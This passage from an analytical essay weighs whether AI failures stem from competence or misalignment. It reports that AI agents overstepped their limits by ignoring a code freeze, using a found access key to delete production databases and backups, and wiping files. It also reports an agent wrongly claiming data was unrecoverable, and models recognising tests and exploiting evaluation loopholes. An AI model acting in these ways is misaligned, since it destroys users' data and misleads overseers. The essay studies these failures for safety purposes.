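These differences have little to do with general capability. Carbon and Opus 5.5 were within a point of each other on the firm's overall index of nine tests, yet Opus was more than four times as likely to guess. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher on that index than GPT-6 Astra and answered more factual questions correctly than any model except Claude Fable 5.2, but its guessing rate was 9 points higher than its predecessor's. In this release, greater capability did not reduce guessing.

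A higher rate doesn't always mean more wrong answers, because a more accurate model has fewer questions left to guess on. Suppose accuracy rises from 60% to 70% while the rate rises from 50% to 59%. Wrong answers fall from 20 in 100 to about 18. The errors premise could still hold in that case, but users would have more reason to distrust the model on questions beyond its knowledge.

The same results also provide some of the best evidence for the incentives premise. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 92% on an earlier version of the test, so it almost never declined to answer when it lacked the correct answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points to 63%. OpenAI therefore halved the number of wrong answers, from about 38 in 100 questions to about 19.

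Google took longer, and its progress shows that a model can know more without guessing less. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro made 35% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions it had to answer from memory, and 55% fewer when it could search. Yet The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* noted that Gemini 3 Pro had struggled with hallucination, and that the next version cut the rate by 38 percentage points. The Gemini 4 models lowered it further.

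When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they were right barely more often than they were wrong. Within a year, Carbon scored 54 on a version from which Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy. We can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from commercial pressure. Google DeepMind published its results on factual accuracy under the heading "Responsibility & Safety", and some of the people who worked on the problem may have thought of it as safety work. Still, customers want reliable answers, and at least one company found a way to provide them in a leading model.

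The scoring of prominent tests has also moved somewhat in the direction Kalai and colleagues wanted. AA-Omniscience is now one of the nine tests in the firm's overall index, so wrong guesses count against a model in a ranking that buyers use. Buyers of legal work have an obvious reason to want material hallucinations penalized, and another of the firm's tests, made with the legal AI company Harvey, gives no credit for work that contains one, even if it meets every other requirement.

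Guessing may not be a competence failure at all. If the model is confident in a wrong date for Kalai's birthday, it is poorly calibrated, which is a matter of skill. If it has little confidence in the date and gives it anyway, it isn't trying to do what the user asked. The hallucination rate counts both. An experimenter could separate them by asking the model, in a different conversation, how confident it is in the same answer. If it usually reports low confidence in dates it had stated without hedging, then training has taught it to guess for a higher score, and more knowledge would give it fewer occasions to guess without changing the habit.

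### What the low rates cost

A model can lower its rate by declining questions that it would have answered correctly, so the low rates might come with lower accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that, on the earlier version of the test, Argon had a rate of 15% and an accuracy of 50%, while GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% and an accuracy of 63%. Their net scores were almost equal, at 42 and 43. Argon was also 5 points less accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model outside its Flash series.

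Three models can be compared on the newer version. Opus's accuracy here is calculated from its net score of 48 and its rate of 50%. The last three columns show what each model would score if each wrong answer deducted 1, 3 or 9 points and the model's answers stayed the same. All figures are per 100 questions and rounded.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Cost 1 | Cost 3 | Cost 9 |
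|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 46 | 42 | 29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 48 | 13 | −91 |

Argon leaves half of the questions without a full answer, which would annoy many users. Carbon answers 10 more correctly and makes only 2 or 3 more mistakes, so keeping the error rate low probably did not require most of Argon's omissions. Carbon may have learned more facts. Opus gets about 7 more right than Carbon but 13 more wrong.

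Which model is best depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Opus scores highest when there is no penalty, as on most tests. Carbon scores highest once the penalty exceeds about 0.6 points, and Argon does above about 4 points. A student looking for ideas might reasonably choose Opus, and a pharmacist checking doses from memory might choose Argon, though in practice the pharmacist should look the doses up. Models might also answer differently if told the penalty in advance, as Kalai and colleagues recommend, and one model could then suit both users.

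The market evidence on this trade-off isn't yet clear. Google was still limiting both Gemini models to selected users when Artificial Analysis tested them, so their low rates show what a developer can build, but are weaker evidence of whether the public will accept hearing "I don't know" so often.

### Harms that don't reach the developer

Guessing on factual questions is a favourable case for the claim that commercial incentives will make AI systems robust, because the person who gets the wrong answer is usually the customer, the errors are common, and testers who know the answers can count them. The incentive to fix a failure is weaker when any of these conditions doesn't hold.

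Some errors mainly harm people who aren't customers. Suppose a shop owner asks a city's chatbot whether the shop may keep its staff's tips, and the chatbot wrongly says yes. The owner is pleased with the answer, and the city has no competitor the owner could switch to. The workers lose money, but they never used the chatbot and may not know why their pay has fallen.

Economists call costs like these externalities. Because of them, a developer may leave a fault alone even when fixing it would benefit society as a whole. Suppose a fault in the database agent costs the developer's customers $200,000 a year and other people $2 million a year, perhaps because a lender reads the damaged records and denies them loans. Fixing it would cost $1 million a year and save $2.2 million, but customers would pay at most $200,000 a year for the fix. The developer has a reason to act only if courts or regulators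 make it bear some of the costs to others, or if press coverage makes the fault embarrassing.

Other errors are too rare to affect sales. Imagine that each year the agent permanently destroys the data of one customer in 10,000. A developer with 2,000 customers would see this about once every five years. A rival with as many customers and an agent ten times safer would see it about once every 50 years. Someone choosing between the two would probably find no incidents at either company in the past year. They would choose on price or speed instead, even though the safer developer had spent money to reduce the risk.

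Other industries don't rely on customers to police such errors. Rabanser and colleagues note that the US aviation regulator uses a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Passengers couldn't enforce that target by switching airlines, since no one flies enough to distinguish it from a risk ten times higher, and buyers of self-driving cars are in much the same position. A large developer can pool reports from millions of users to notice faults that no single customer would, but it won't necessarily lose money because of those faults.

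Then there are errors that users don't detect. People often ask a question because they don't know the answer, so a confident falsehood can look just as good to them as the truth. This changes the scoring example considerably. Suppose that a user values an answer that seems right at 1 point and an "I don't know" at 0, and that a wrong answer costs the user 3 points. But the user catches only one wrong answer in five, and is happy with the rest. To this user, a guess with a 50% chance of being right seems to be worth

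0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−3)) = 0.6

points on average, when its true value is −1. A developer that trained its model on this user's ratings would teach it to guess, even more firmly than a test with no penalty would. With these numbers, users would have to catch more than half of all wrong answers before guessing began to count against the model.

Independent testers can make up for some of this by publishing error rates that ordinary users could not work out. This works for questions with established answers, such as birthdays and points of law. It is harder for the database agent's report that last night's backup is complete, which staff could check only by restoring the backup, and impossible for tasks whose results nobody can check. On those tasks, a guess seems to earn full credit whether or not it is right.

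## Rare errors with severe consequences

A developer may have little commercial reason to fix a fault that destroys one customer's data every few years. Someone who accepts the severity premise can tolerate such faults, because they expect the errors left in a well-meaning system to be small, or expect that staff can reverse or contain them. Whether that is reasonable depends on both how many severe errors happen and how bad each one is.

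### Falling error rates and rising use

The expected number of severe errors is

expected severe errors = exposure × rate of severe errors

where exposure is the number of occasions on which a system could make such an error. Suppose that companies let database agents run 1 million deletions a year, and that one deletion in 100,000 destroys data for good. That makes 10 disasters a year. If the next model is ten times safer and companies use it a hundred times as much, it will run 100 million deletions and cause 100 disasters. Each deletion is safer than before, but there are ten times as many disasters.

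The number of disasters will rise unless the error rate falls at least as fast as use grows. If use triples and the error rate halves every year, the number of disasters grows by 50% a year and is about 58 times as large after ten years.

The share of errors that are severe can also change. An agent that only drafts deletions for staff to run can't destroy anything by itself. Once staff trust it to run them, a misunderstanding can wipe a database table. If errors become ten times rarer but the share that do severe damage rises from 1% to 20%, severe errors become twice as common.

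More errors by AI systems need not mean more harm overall, because people make mistakes too. If staff would otherwise have run the same 100 million deletions and destroyed data in one of every 10,000, they would have caused 10,000 disasters, compared with the agents' 100. But cheap agents will also run some deletions that companies would never have paid staff to do, and all the damage from those is additional.

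### How much testing it takes to show that failures are rare

Ordinary tests are too short to measure the rate of severe errors. Suppose a system has the same chance *p* of a severe failure on every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

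(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. For a failure rate of 1%, the bound gives about 300 runs without a failure. To support the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, a tester would need about three billion hours without a catastrophic failure, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night about 340 years.

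By the same bound, a typical AI test can reveal little about disasters. In the airline customer-service test that Rabanser and colleagues used, most of the rules that agents broke were of low or moderate severity, and the most common breaches were wrong charges and refunds. The best models rarely committed severe breaches, which gives some support to the severity premise. But five runs of 26 tasks make only 130 trials, so a model that committed no severe breaches in the test could still commit them as often as about once in 43 tasks. The real uncertainty is larger, because five runs of the same task are not independent.

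The severity score also has a narrow range. A minor breach scores 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a severe one 1, so the worst breach counts as only four times as bad as a minor one. But wiping an airline's bookings could cost thousands of times as much as getting a refund wrong.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this kind of calculation to self-driving cars in 2016. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving nonstop at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

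Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has now driven about that far. The mileages it reports for five of its operating areas add up to 271 million through June 2026. However, the calculation assumes no deaths and no changes to the cars or roads. Whenever Waymo changes its software, the old miles become weaker evidence about the current cars. Showing that the cars are ten times safer than people would take 2.75 billion miles without a death.

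Aircraft makers can't wait three billion hours either, so they rely on analysis of the parts. If three controls each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a given hour, and they fail independently, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is one in a billion. A tester can check the failure rate of each control in about 3,000 hours. Rabanser and colleagues mention that US nuclear regulators model thousands of ways in which a reactor could fail. This kind of analysis is much harder inside a neural network. Recognising backups, for example, isn't the job of a separate part whose failures an engineer could count. Engineers can still put separate controls around the network, but the safety case then depends on those controls failing independently.

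### Waymo's safety record and its recalls

Waymo provides some of the best evidence that an AI system's severe errors can become rare, although the figures are its own. Waymo (2026) reported that through March its cars had been in 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas, regardless of fault. By the end of June the figure was 95%. Crashes that set off an airbag were 82% less common.

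That 95% corresponds to 55 fewer serious crashes, so Waymo's cars were in about 3 where human drivers would have been in about 58. Because 3 is such a small number, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, though even 85% would be a great improvement.

Waymo's mileage is also growing fast. Its cars drove roughly 50 million miles in those five areas between the end of March and the end of June, nearly a fifth of their total there. If they drove a hundred times that total at the same crash rate, they would be in about 300 serious crashes, compared with about 5,800 for human drivers covering the same distance. Driverless taxis mostly replace human driving, so the increase in AI errors would come with a much larger decrease in human errors.

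We can learn little from the crash figures about faults that haven't yet hurt anyone. In June 2026, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars because their software could fail to recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways. According to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, cars had driven past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones.

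A similar problem led to stronger action in November, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* lists the department's reasons. Three cars had driven into restricted construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety".

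Days later, Waymo issued two more recalls, as Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*. One was for entering closed freeway lanes, and the other for mistakes where a person was directing traffic. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, described the second fault as failing to stay stopped for police hand signals, and said Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counted 11 entries into closed lanes. Waymo had no final fix for this fault, so it kept its cars off freeways.

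A more capable driving system would probably have avoided most of these errors, which came from misreading signs, lanes and gestures that a careful human driver can usually interpret. That fits the errors premise, but the harm stayed small for other reasons. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault, which may be partly luck, since people are often working in closed lanes. Waymo then prevented further entries by taking its cars off freeways. This was the closest it came to a fleet-wide stoppage in these cases, and it could do so because it could still earn money from the cars on city streets.

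### When every copy has the same fault

Cars that run the same software can all have the same fault, whereas human drivers make different mistakes. ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reported that, according to the US road safety regulator, every car in Waymo's June recall had the software fault.

A shared fault doesn't always make copies fail at the same time. Only 11 Waymo trips are known to have led into closed lanes, because a car had to meet a closure and misread it before the fault mattered. The danger is greater when the copies also share a trigger. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same database agent, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of losing all its data. If the losses are independent, about one company a year loses its data. But suppose the agent fails only after a certain kind of update to the database product, which all 1,000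 companies receive on the same night. If such an update has a 0.1% chance of arriving in any year, the average is still one loss a year, but all 1,000 companies lose their data together about once in a thousand years.

A company that loses its data can get help from data-recovery firms, its insurer and competitors with spare capacity, but a thousand companies can't all do so on the same night. If they are hospitals, none can send its patients to a neighbour with working records. Losses therefore do more damage per company when they happen together, even if the average number of losses is the same. The risk is also harder to notice beforehand, because years of separate operation at 1,000 companies may look like a lot of independent evidence when none of them has met the condition that triggers the failure.

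Shared software has an advantage too, because a developer that finds a fault can repair every copy, while humans learn from one another's crashes much more slowly. But the repair may also fail in every copy. In late 2025, Waymo updated its software after its cars drove past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing and stop arms out. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the regulator began examining this repair in November 2026, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the update. The recall filing reported no collisions. A driving system that understood school buses better would presumably have needed no repair, and this case gives reason to doubt that developers can always get the same result by patching one situation at a time.

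### AI agents that deleted databases

Companies have introduced AI agents less cautiously than driverless cars, and several agents have already made errors like the hypothetical ones described earlier in this section. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change, but the agent deleted the production database, which held the application's live data. SFist (2025) reported that the agent had also ignored an instruction to show all proposed changes before making them.

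The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. In posts that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked after all. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, offered a refund. According to Fortune (2025), the company also began automatically separating test and production databases, improved its rollback system and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

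People disagree about whether to call this a competence failure. Fortune reported that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer about the rollback or not known that recovery was possible. Only the second is clearly a lack of knowledge. The original deletion is just as ambiguous. Shah and colleagues would probably call it misalignment under their broad definition of knowing, because the agent had the instruction available. An expert in Saeri, Graham and colleagues' survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) took a similar view of a coding agent that dropped a table from a production database, arguing that the subtask the agent had set itself was "still an AI goal" in conflict with a human one.

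Tom's Hardware quoted the Replit agent as saying it had "panicked instead of thinking". This doesn't establish the cause, since a language model can write a plausible account of a mistake without any record of what caused it. A more capable agent would probably have known about the rollback. It might also have kept better track of the freeze, but if the agent had given that instruction too little weight, more programming skill would not have helped. Denying the agent access to the production database would have worked in either case.

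In April 2026, an agent in the programming tool Cursor, running on one of Anthropic's Claude Opus models, deleted the production database and backups of a startup called PocketOS. According to Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, the agent was doing a routine task when it found an access key in the company's code, which it used to reach the database. Smith and Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, both reported that the deletion took nine seconds.

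This agent may have misunderstood what the key was for, or cared too little about whether it had permission to use it. A more capable agent that was trying to help would probably have stopped to ask. But this agent could do so much damage only because the key gave it access to the production database and it could also reach the backups. Once the backups were gone, the data could be recovered only from copies the agent could not reach.

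A case from July 2026 is a much clearer competence failure. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, described how Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's production database for a test database and destroyed it. The title is the agent's report to the developer, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame." Backups restored only part of the data. Opus 5 would have avoided the loss if it had correctly identified the database, so in that sense more competence was the remedy. Yet Opus 5 was much newer than any model Replit could have used a year earlier. Antipov drew a lesson about the danger of unrestricted access rights, and narrower rights would have protected the data even when the model misidentified the database.

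Other losses may be harder to reverse. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season, erasing months of work and leaving the show unable to air. The headline account doesn't establish whether the agent misunderstood a task or ignored a restriction, so we can't easily tell whether a more capable agent would have avoided the deletion. A copy that the agent couldn't delete would have limited the harm.

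Reports like these can show that an error is possible, but not how common it is. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a report by Cyera, a security company that sells protection against such damage, collects 188 cases of agents causing harm without an attacker. We can't turn that count into an error rate without knowing how many tasks agents completed. If they had run a billion, 188 failures would be a very good record, at least for failures that people reported. The cases do show that recent models still make this kind of mistake, and that backups or permission settings outside the model often limit the harm.

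### Do safety practices for people work for AI?

Shah and colleagues expect standard safety engineering to work about as well for AI mistakes as for human ones. The database cases support them in one respect, because familiar precautions would have prevented or reduced most of the damage. Engineers know to keep tests away from live data, grant no more access than a job needs, and store backups somewhere else. After the Replit deletion, Lemkin recalled a colleague teaching, in 2005 or earlier, that the first rule was never to touch the production database.

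The same cases show that companies do not always take these precautions before giving an agent access. Replit separated its databases after the deletion, as the incentives premise predicts, but this did not protect PocketOS or the developer who used Opus 5. They had different tools and had to discover their own weak points. Precautions designed for people also depend on assumptions that may not hold for AI agents.

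AI agents can act too quickly for the assumption that someone can step in before a mistake does too much damage. A colleague might notice an engineer deleting the wrong folders one after another, but the PocketOS agent did its damage in nine seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported an allegation that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, or about 466 a second, which is too fast for anyone to read the file names, let alone judge whether the files matter.

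People can also wipe a database with one command, so the speed of a single action is nothing new. Engineers protect against this by delaying deletion, for example by hiding deleted records for 30 days before erasing them. This works just as well for an agent, as long as the agent can't cancel the delay. The delay makes a severe error recoverable without making it less likely, which is the best case for the severity premise.

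Another assumption is that people who check one another's work miss different things. Suppose the database agent proposes a disastrous deletion once in 1,000 requests, and a checker misses one bad request in 100. If the checker is no worse at spotting this agent's errors than anyone else's, a disaster gets through once in 100,000 requests. But if the checker is a copy of the same model and misses half of the agent's errors because it misunderstands the same things, a disaster gets through once in 2,000 requests, 50 times as often. A company that tested the checker only on other people's mistakes would not discover this.

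Human reviewers are more likely to have different blind spots, but they have limited time. Rabanser and colleagues argue that coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because a person usually approves their work before it takes effect, so they would demand more reliability from an agent that acts alone. But if a company has 1,000 database agents that each request 50 deletions a day, it would need about 104 people working eight hours a day to spend a minute on each request, and most companies would rather switch off the review.

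Even a company that paid for all these reviewers might not get careful review. If one request in 10,000 is disastrous, a reviewer who handles 480 a day will see one about every 21 working days, after approving thousands that were fine, and could easily approve that one too. The company could instead ask people to review only irreversible deletions. If these are 2% of the total, two reviewers could almost handle them. But the company should use a fixed rule to identify them, because an agent that wrongly believes a deletion is reversible won't ask for a review.

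Shah and colleagues themselves expect supervision to become harder as AI systems surpass their overseers, especially at machine scale and speed. For sufficiently powerful systems, they plan to use AI to help with oversight instead of relying on people alone. This makes sense for misalignment, the problem they propose it for. But the safety-engineering reply depends on a human check, which may gradually become an AI check that is more likely to make the same mistakes as the system it oversees.

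### Tests and trial stages

Testing relies on a system behaving in use much as it does in the test. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Its main concern is that developers might miss dangerous capabilities, but the problem could also affect tests for honest mistakes. An agent that recognises a test might check its work more thoroughly than it does in real use, without any intention to deceive, and the test would then underestimate how often it makes mistakes.

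Staged deployment avoids this problem by using real work as the test, but it assumes that each stage resembles the next. Shah and colleagues explicitly assume that general capabilities won't jump suddenly when inputs such as computing power grow gradually. If they are right, developers can find mistaken assumptions at one stage and correct them before the next.

The 3/*n* bound shows how much risk remains even when nothing jumps. Suppose the company tries its agent on 1,000 deletions and has no disaster. The failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would produce 30 disasters if the next stage involves 10,000 deletions. The same is true of every later stage ten times as large as all the disaster-free experience before it. The company would normally stop after the first disaster or two, so the actual number should be much lower. Staged deployment is therefore a good way to handle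 errors if a company can survive a few of them, but it gives much weaker protection if a single one is unacceptable.

Some errors may never appear in the early stages. In *Position*, Jin and Lee (2025) argue that catastrophic surprises are inevitable in complex AI systems and that fixed tests will miss them. They compare the real world with the world as an agent perceives it. The agent may misjudge how likely or how severe a rare outcome is. Their "robustness gap" is the value the agent loses by following the plan that looks best in the perceived world instead of the one that is best in the real world.

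Suppose the database agent can ask staff before a deletion, which costs $10 of their time, or delete the records at once. The deletion is wrong 1% of the time. Restoring the records from a backup costs $100, but 1% of backups are faulty, and then the company loses $1 million. If the agent believes that backups always work, it expects deleting at once to cost 1% of $100, or $1, so it doesn't ask. The true expected cost is

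0.01 × (0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × $1,000,000) ≈ $101

and the robustness gap is $101 − $10, or $91 per deletion. Only one deletion in 10,000 is both wrong and impossible to restore. After 1,000 deletions, the agent will most likely have saved staff a lot of time and caused no serious loss, so a trial would seem to confirm that it was right not to ask.

Jin and Lee adapt a theorem that no such gap arises if the world has only two states or the agent takes only one step. With at least three states and two steps, some false beliefs make the gap catastrophic. Catastrophic misjudgements are therefore possible in almost any realistic setting, but the theorem doesn't show that every agent makes them, so "inevitable" is too strong. A more capable agent might also learn from reading that backups sometimes fail, before one of its own does.

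Their practical advice is less controversial. They want developers to keep exposing systems to rare events under controlled conditions, in simulations or on a small scale, even after deployment. For instance, the company could give its agent copies of the database with faulty backups and see whether it tries to restore one before deleting anything. Such tests can make a one-in-10,000 event happen every time. But the company has to think of the event first, and Jin and Lee worry mainly about events that nobody has thought of.

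### What 272 experts expected

Saeri, Graham and colleagues' survey is one of the few attempts to compare the danger from unreliable AI with other AI risks. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Over three rounds between September and November 2025, 272 experts considered 24 risks, including AI pursuing goals in conflict with people's and a "lack of capability or robustness".

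Experts estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe within five years, assuming that governments and organisations made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to prevent it. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The average estimate was between 5% and 10% for lack of capability or robustness, and 9% for conflicting goals. It was at least 5% for every risk and above 10% for only five.

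These answers imply a smaller gap between the two risks than Shah and colleagues do. If the chance of a catastrophe from unreliable AI is at least 5%, then conflicting goals are at most 1.8 times as likely to cause one. Removing 1.8% of the risk from unreliability would then do at least as much good as removing 1% of the risk from conflicting goals. The comparative claim could still be true, but it would depend mostly on which risk was easier to reduce.

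There are good reasons to doubt the exact numbers. Saeri and colleagues recruited specialists in AI risk, who may worry about it more than other experts do, and asked them to rate only risks within their own expertise, so different groups rated different risks. The specialists had no record as accurate forecasters. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower estimates for catastrophes by 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%, although they used a stricter definition. Since $100 billion in losses counts as a catastrophe in the study, an expert who gives a high estimate may not expect many deaths.

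The experts' written reasons are more informative about the severity premise than their percentages. One expert expected AI systems to remain brittle when given unexpected inputs, and thought catastrophe possible if fragile systems supported national infrastructure or defence with no backup. But the same expert thought stress testing, fail-safe design and human oversight would reduce the risk considerably, leaving mostly minor or moderately serious harm. This view is close to Shah and colleagues' position.

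Another expected that companies in a rush would ignore unusual cases, which could cause havoc in finance. A third thought that whoever deploys a system should be responsible for making sure it suits the job, but complained that developers do not clearly tell deployers how capable and robust it is. If so, the people who decide on backups and permissions may not know which errors to prepare for.

The expert who described the dropped table estimated the damage at perhaps a few thousand dollars for a small company. On the survey's scale, a loss of less than $10,000 is negligible and one of up to $1 million is minor, so most known database deletions are probably far from catastrophic. But the expert also imagined the same error in the passenger records of the US aviation authorities, where it "would cause mayhem". The agent could make that mistake with its current abilities if it had access to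 a more important database.

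## Competence that comes too late or cannot be checked

An AI agent that mistakes live data for test data does little harm until somebody connects it to a database that matters. The timing premise is that AI systems will become competent before people trust them with decisions where one error would be catastrophic. An aviation authority can make that true for its passenger records by refusing to connect the agent until it is competent. But refusing doesn't help if a danger arrives whether or not anybody is ready, or if nobody can tell when the system is competent.

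### Knowing which actions are irreversible

Wei Dai raised the problem of timing in 2018, in comments on Christiano's definition of alignment. Dai thought the split between motivation and competence could be useful, but objected that it classed two crucial and urgent tasks as competence: helping people understand their own values, and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs.

Dai worried about well-meaning AI systems as well as hostile ones. Machine learning systems often fail on unfamiliar or adversarial inputs, and Dai saw no reason to expect human values to hold up better. An aligned AI might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up, or invent something far more addictive than today's video games. If someone asked it for help with a moral question, it might give a wrong but extremely persuasive argument.

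Shah expected a well-motivated system to help people understand their values, and to avoid irreversible, high-impact actions in the meantime. Dai agreed that a system could easily see the need to help, but thought that helping would be much harder. Dai also asked how a system could tell which actions were high-impact before it knew what people valued. Even whether an action is "reversible" depends on values, because nobody can undo all of its consequences and people want to undo the ones that matter.

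Suppose the company's database agent finds two linked accounts with different addresses and copies the newer address to both. Staff can restore the old address in seconds, so the agent treats the change as reversible and doesn't ask first. But the customer had moved to escape a violent former partner, who can log in to the other account and has now seen the new address. Restoring the old address doesn't undo that. To recognise the change as irreversible, the agent needed to know that revealing this address, unlike most, could put the customer in danger.

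A cautious system could avoid any action that would be irreversible under any values its users might plausibly hold. Dai thought this would work only if the system was already fairly sure of those values, because otherwise it would have to rule out almost every action. Dai's example was a negative utilitarian, roughly someone who cares only about reducing suffering. Such a person might conclude they should spend everything they have on preventing space colonisation, and would then count any other use of their money as an irreversible loss.

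Shah's reply works better for the database agent than for the systems whose mistakes would matter most. In everyday work, most people agree that deleting a backup or publishing a secret is hard to undo, and an AI system can learn this from them without a theory of value. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar point in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, observing that hardly anyone has much sense of what other people would value after long reflection. A reader of the essay answered that people get by without this knowledge only because they rarely subject one another to major distributional shifts. A very powerful AI system might cause such shifts often.

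### Defences that are needed early

Shah conceded that waiting might not work against manipulation. If a rival's AI can talk someone out of a belief in an afternoon, an assistant that needs another year of development to recognise the manipulation can't protect them. This is an exception to the timing premise, because the attacker chooses when to attack.

Dai asked why Shah thought this problem was further away, and argued that some people should work on it now even if Shah was right, because if the problem turned out to be very hard, people would need persuasive evidence of that early enough to choose another strategy, such as delaying advanced AI.

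Christiano regretted having used a definition to rank research, but he still considered motivation more urgent, for what he said were entirely quantitative reasons. He put the chance that AI would become solidly superhuman within roughly 20 years at more than a third, and guessed that misalignment would then destroy about 20% of the value of the future. That comes to an expected loss of about 0.3% of that value a year. He thought work on how society's values change was perhaps ten times less cost-effective, partly because most people make little effort to steer changes in their own values, so understanding those changes better might not help much.

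Dai thought the two risks were comparable in size. But Dai also pointed out that even if Christiano was right about the factor of ten, about 20 people were working full-time on motivation and apparently nobody was working on the corruption of values. A ratio of ten to one would mean at least two people working on it. Christiano agreed that the ratio sounded right. Someone can therefore accept that motivation matters more and still think the next researcher should work on something else, which is a problem for the comparative claim.

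Christiano also wrote that Dai's worry could come true if AI greatly sped up the changes that distort people's values without speeding up research on how to prevent the damage. He put the chance of this at perhaps 50%. People would then have to get through these changes with whatever understanding they had when the changes began.

Three years later, he described the same danger on Filan's podcast, AXRP. Some risks arise early in the transition to advanced AI, when people must do most of the work because AI systems are not yet competent enough to help much. Of these risks, he was most scared that humanity would go wrong in working out what it wants. Ordinary capability progress depends heavily on second tries, but a society that takes a bad path may end up content with where it is, and nobody outside it can point out the mistake and let it try again.

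### A good planner with a false belief

In a later review of Christiano's post, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected to treating competence as a single scale. A system that is bad at everything will make silly and fairly harmless mistakes, and one that is better than people at everything will make mistakes no worse than theirs. But a system could be far better than people at planning and worse than them at working out what is true. A well-intentioned mistake could then be a sophisticated plan that is catastrophic for the user.

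Kosoy's example was a superhuman AI, Alpha, that comes to believe it is inside a simulation run by another agent, Beta. The simulation would look exactly like the real Earth up to a certain moment, so nothing Alpha has seen counts against the idea. Beta has designed the simulation so that, after that moment, an irreversible action that suits Beta seems right. If Alpha is really on Earth, that action would be a disaster for its user, even though Alpha was trying to help.

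Shah replied that if Alpha could predict that its user would forbid the action, it would be hard to call Alpha aligned. Kosoy answered that Alpha might predict the opposite, because the user in the simulated world would approve. The real user might even approve, if somebody had manipulated them.

Shah accepted that flawed reasoning about the world could lead to catastrophe in this way, but saw no argument that it was likely. The first very capable systems might not think about simulations at all, or it might be impossible to construct such a convincing false hypothesis. In general, he would be surprised if well-meant plans led to catastrophe, especially if they came from systems that people had trained to accept correction. Above all, he saw no reason to think this more likely than an AI pursuing the wrong goal.

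Kosoy replied that an unlikely risk can still be urgent if it is large enough and the solution takes long enough to find. Kosoy also doubted that intent alignment was clear enough to build on. Suppose a system infers its user's goals from their behaviour, but gets them entirely wrong because it makes bad assumptions about how people behave. It is hard to say whether such a system is trying to do what the user wants but is mistaken about what that is, or is pursuing something else.

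The simulation scenario is unusual, and Shah's doubts about it seem reasonable. Kosoy's broader point requires only a system that is better at acting than at understanding its situation. Claude Opus 5 was in that position when it mistook a developer's production database for a test one. But that error took a single command, which is very different from carrying out an elaborate plan without anyone interrupting it.

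### Fast progress on checkable tasks

There is good evidence that AI competence is uneven. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models as "jagged" because they reach expert level on many difficult tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* gives the example of an AI shopkeeper that sold metal objects to Anthropic's staff at a loss because it hadn't looked up what they cost. It also sometimes made up the account customers should send their payments to.

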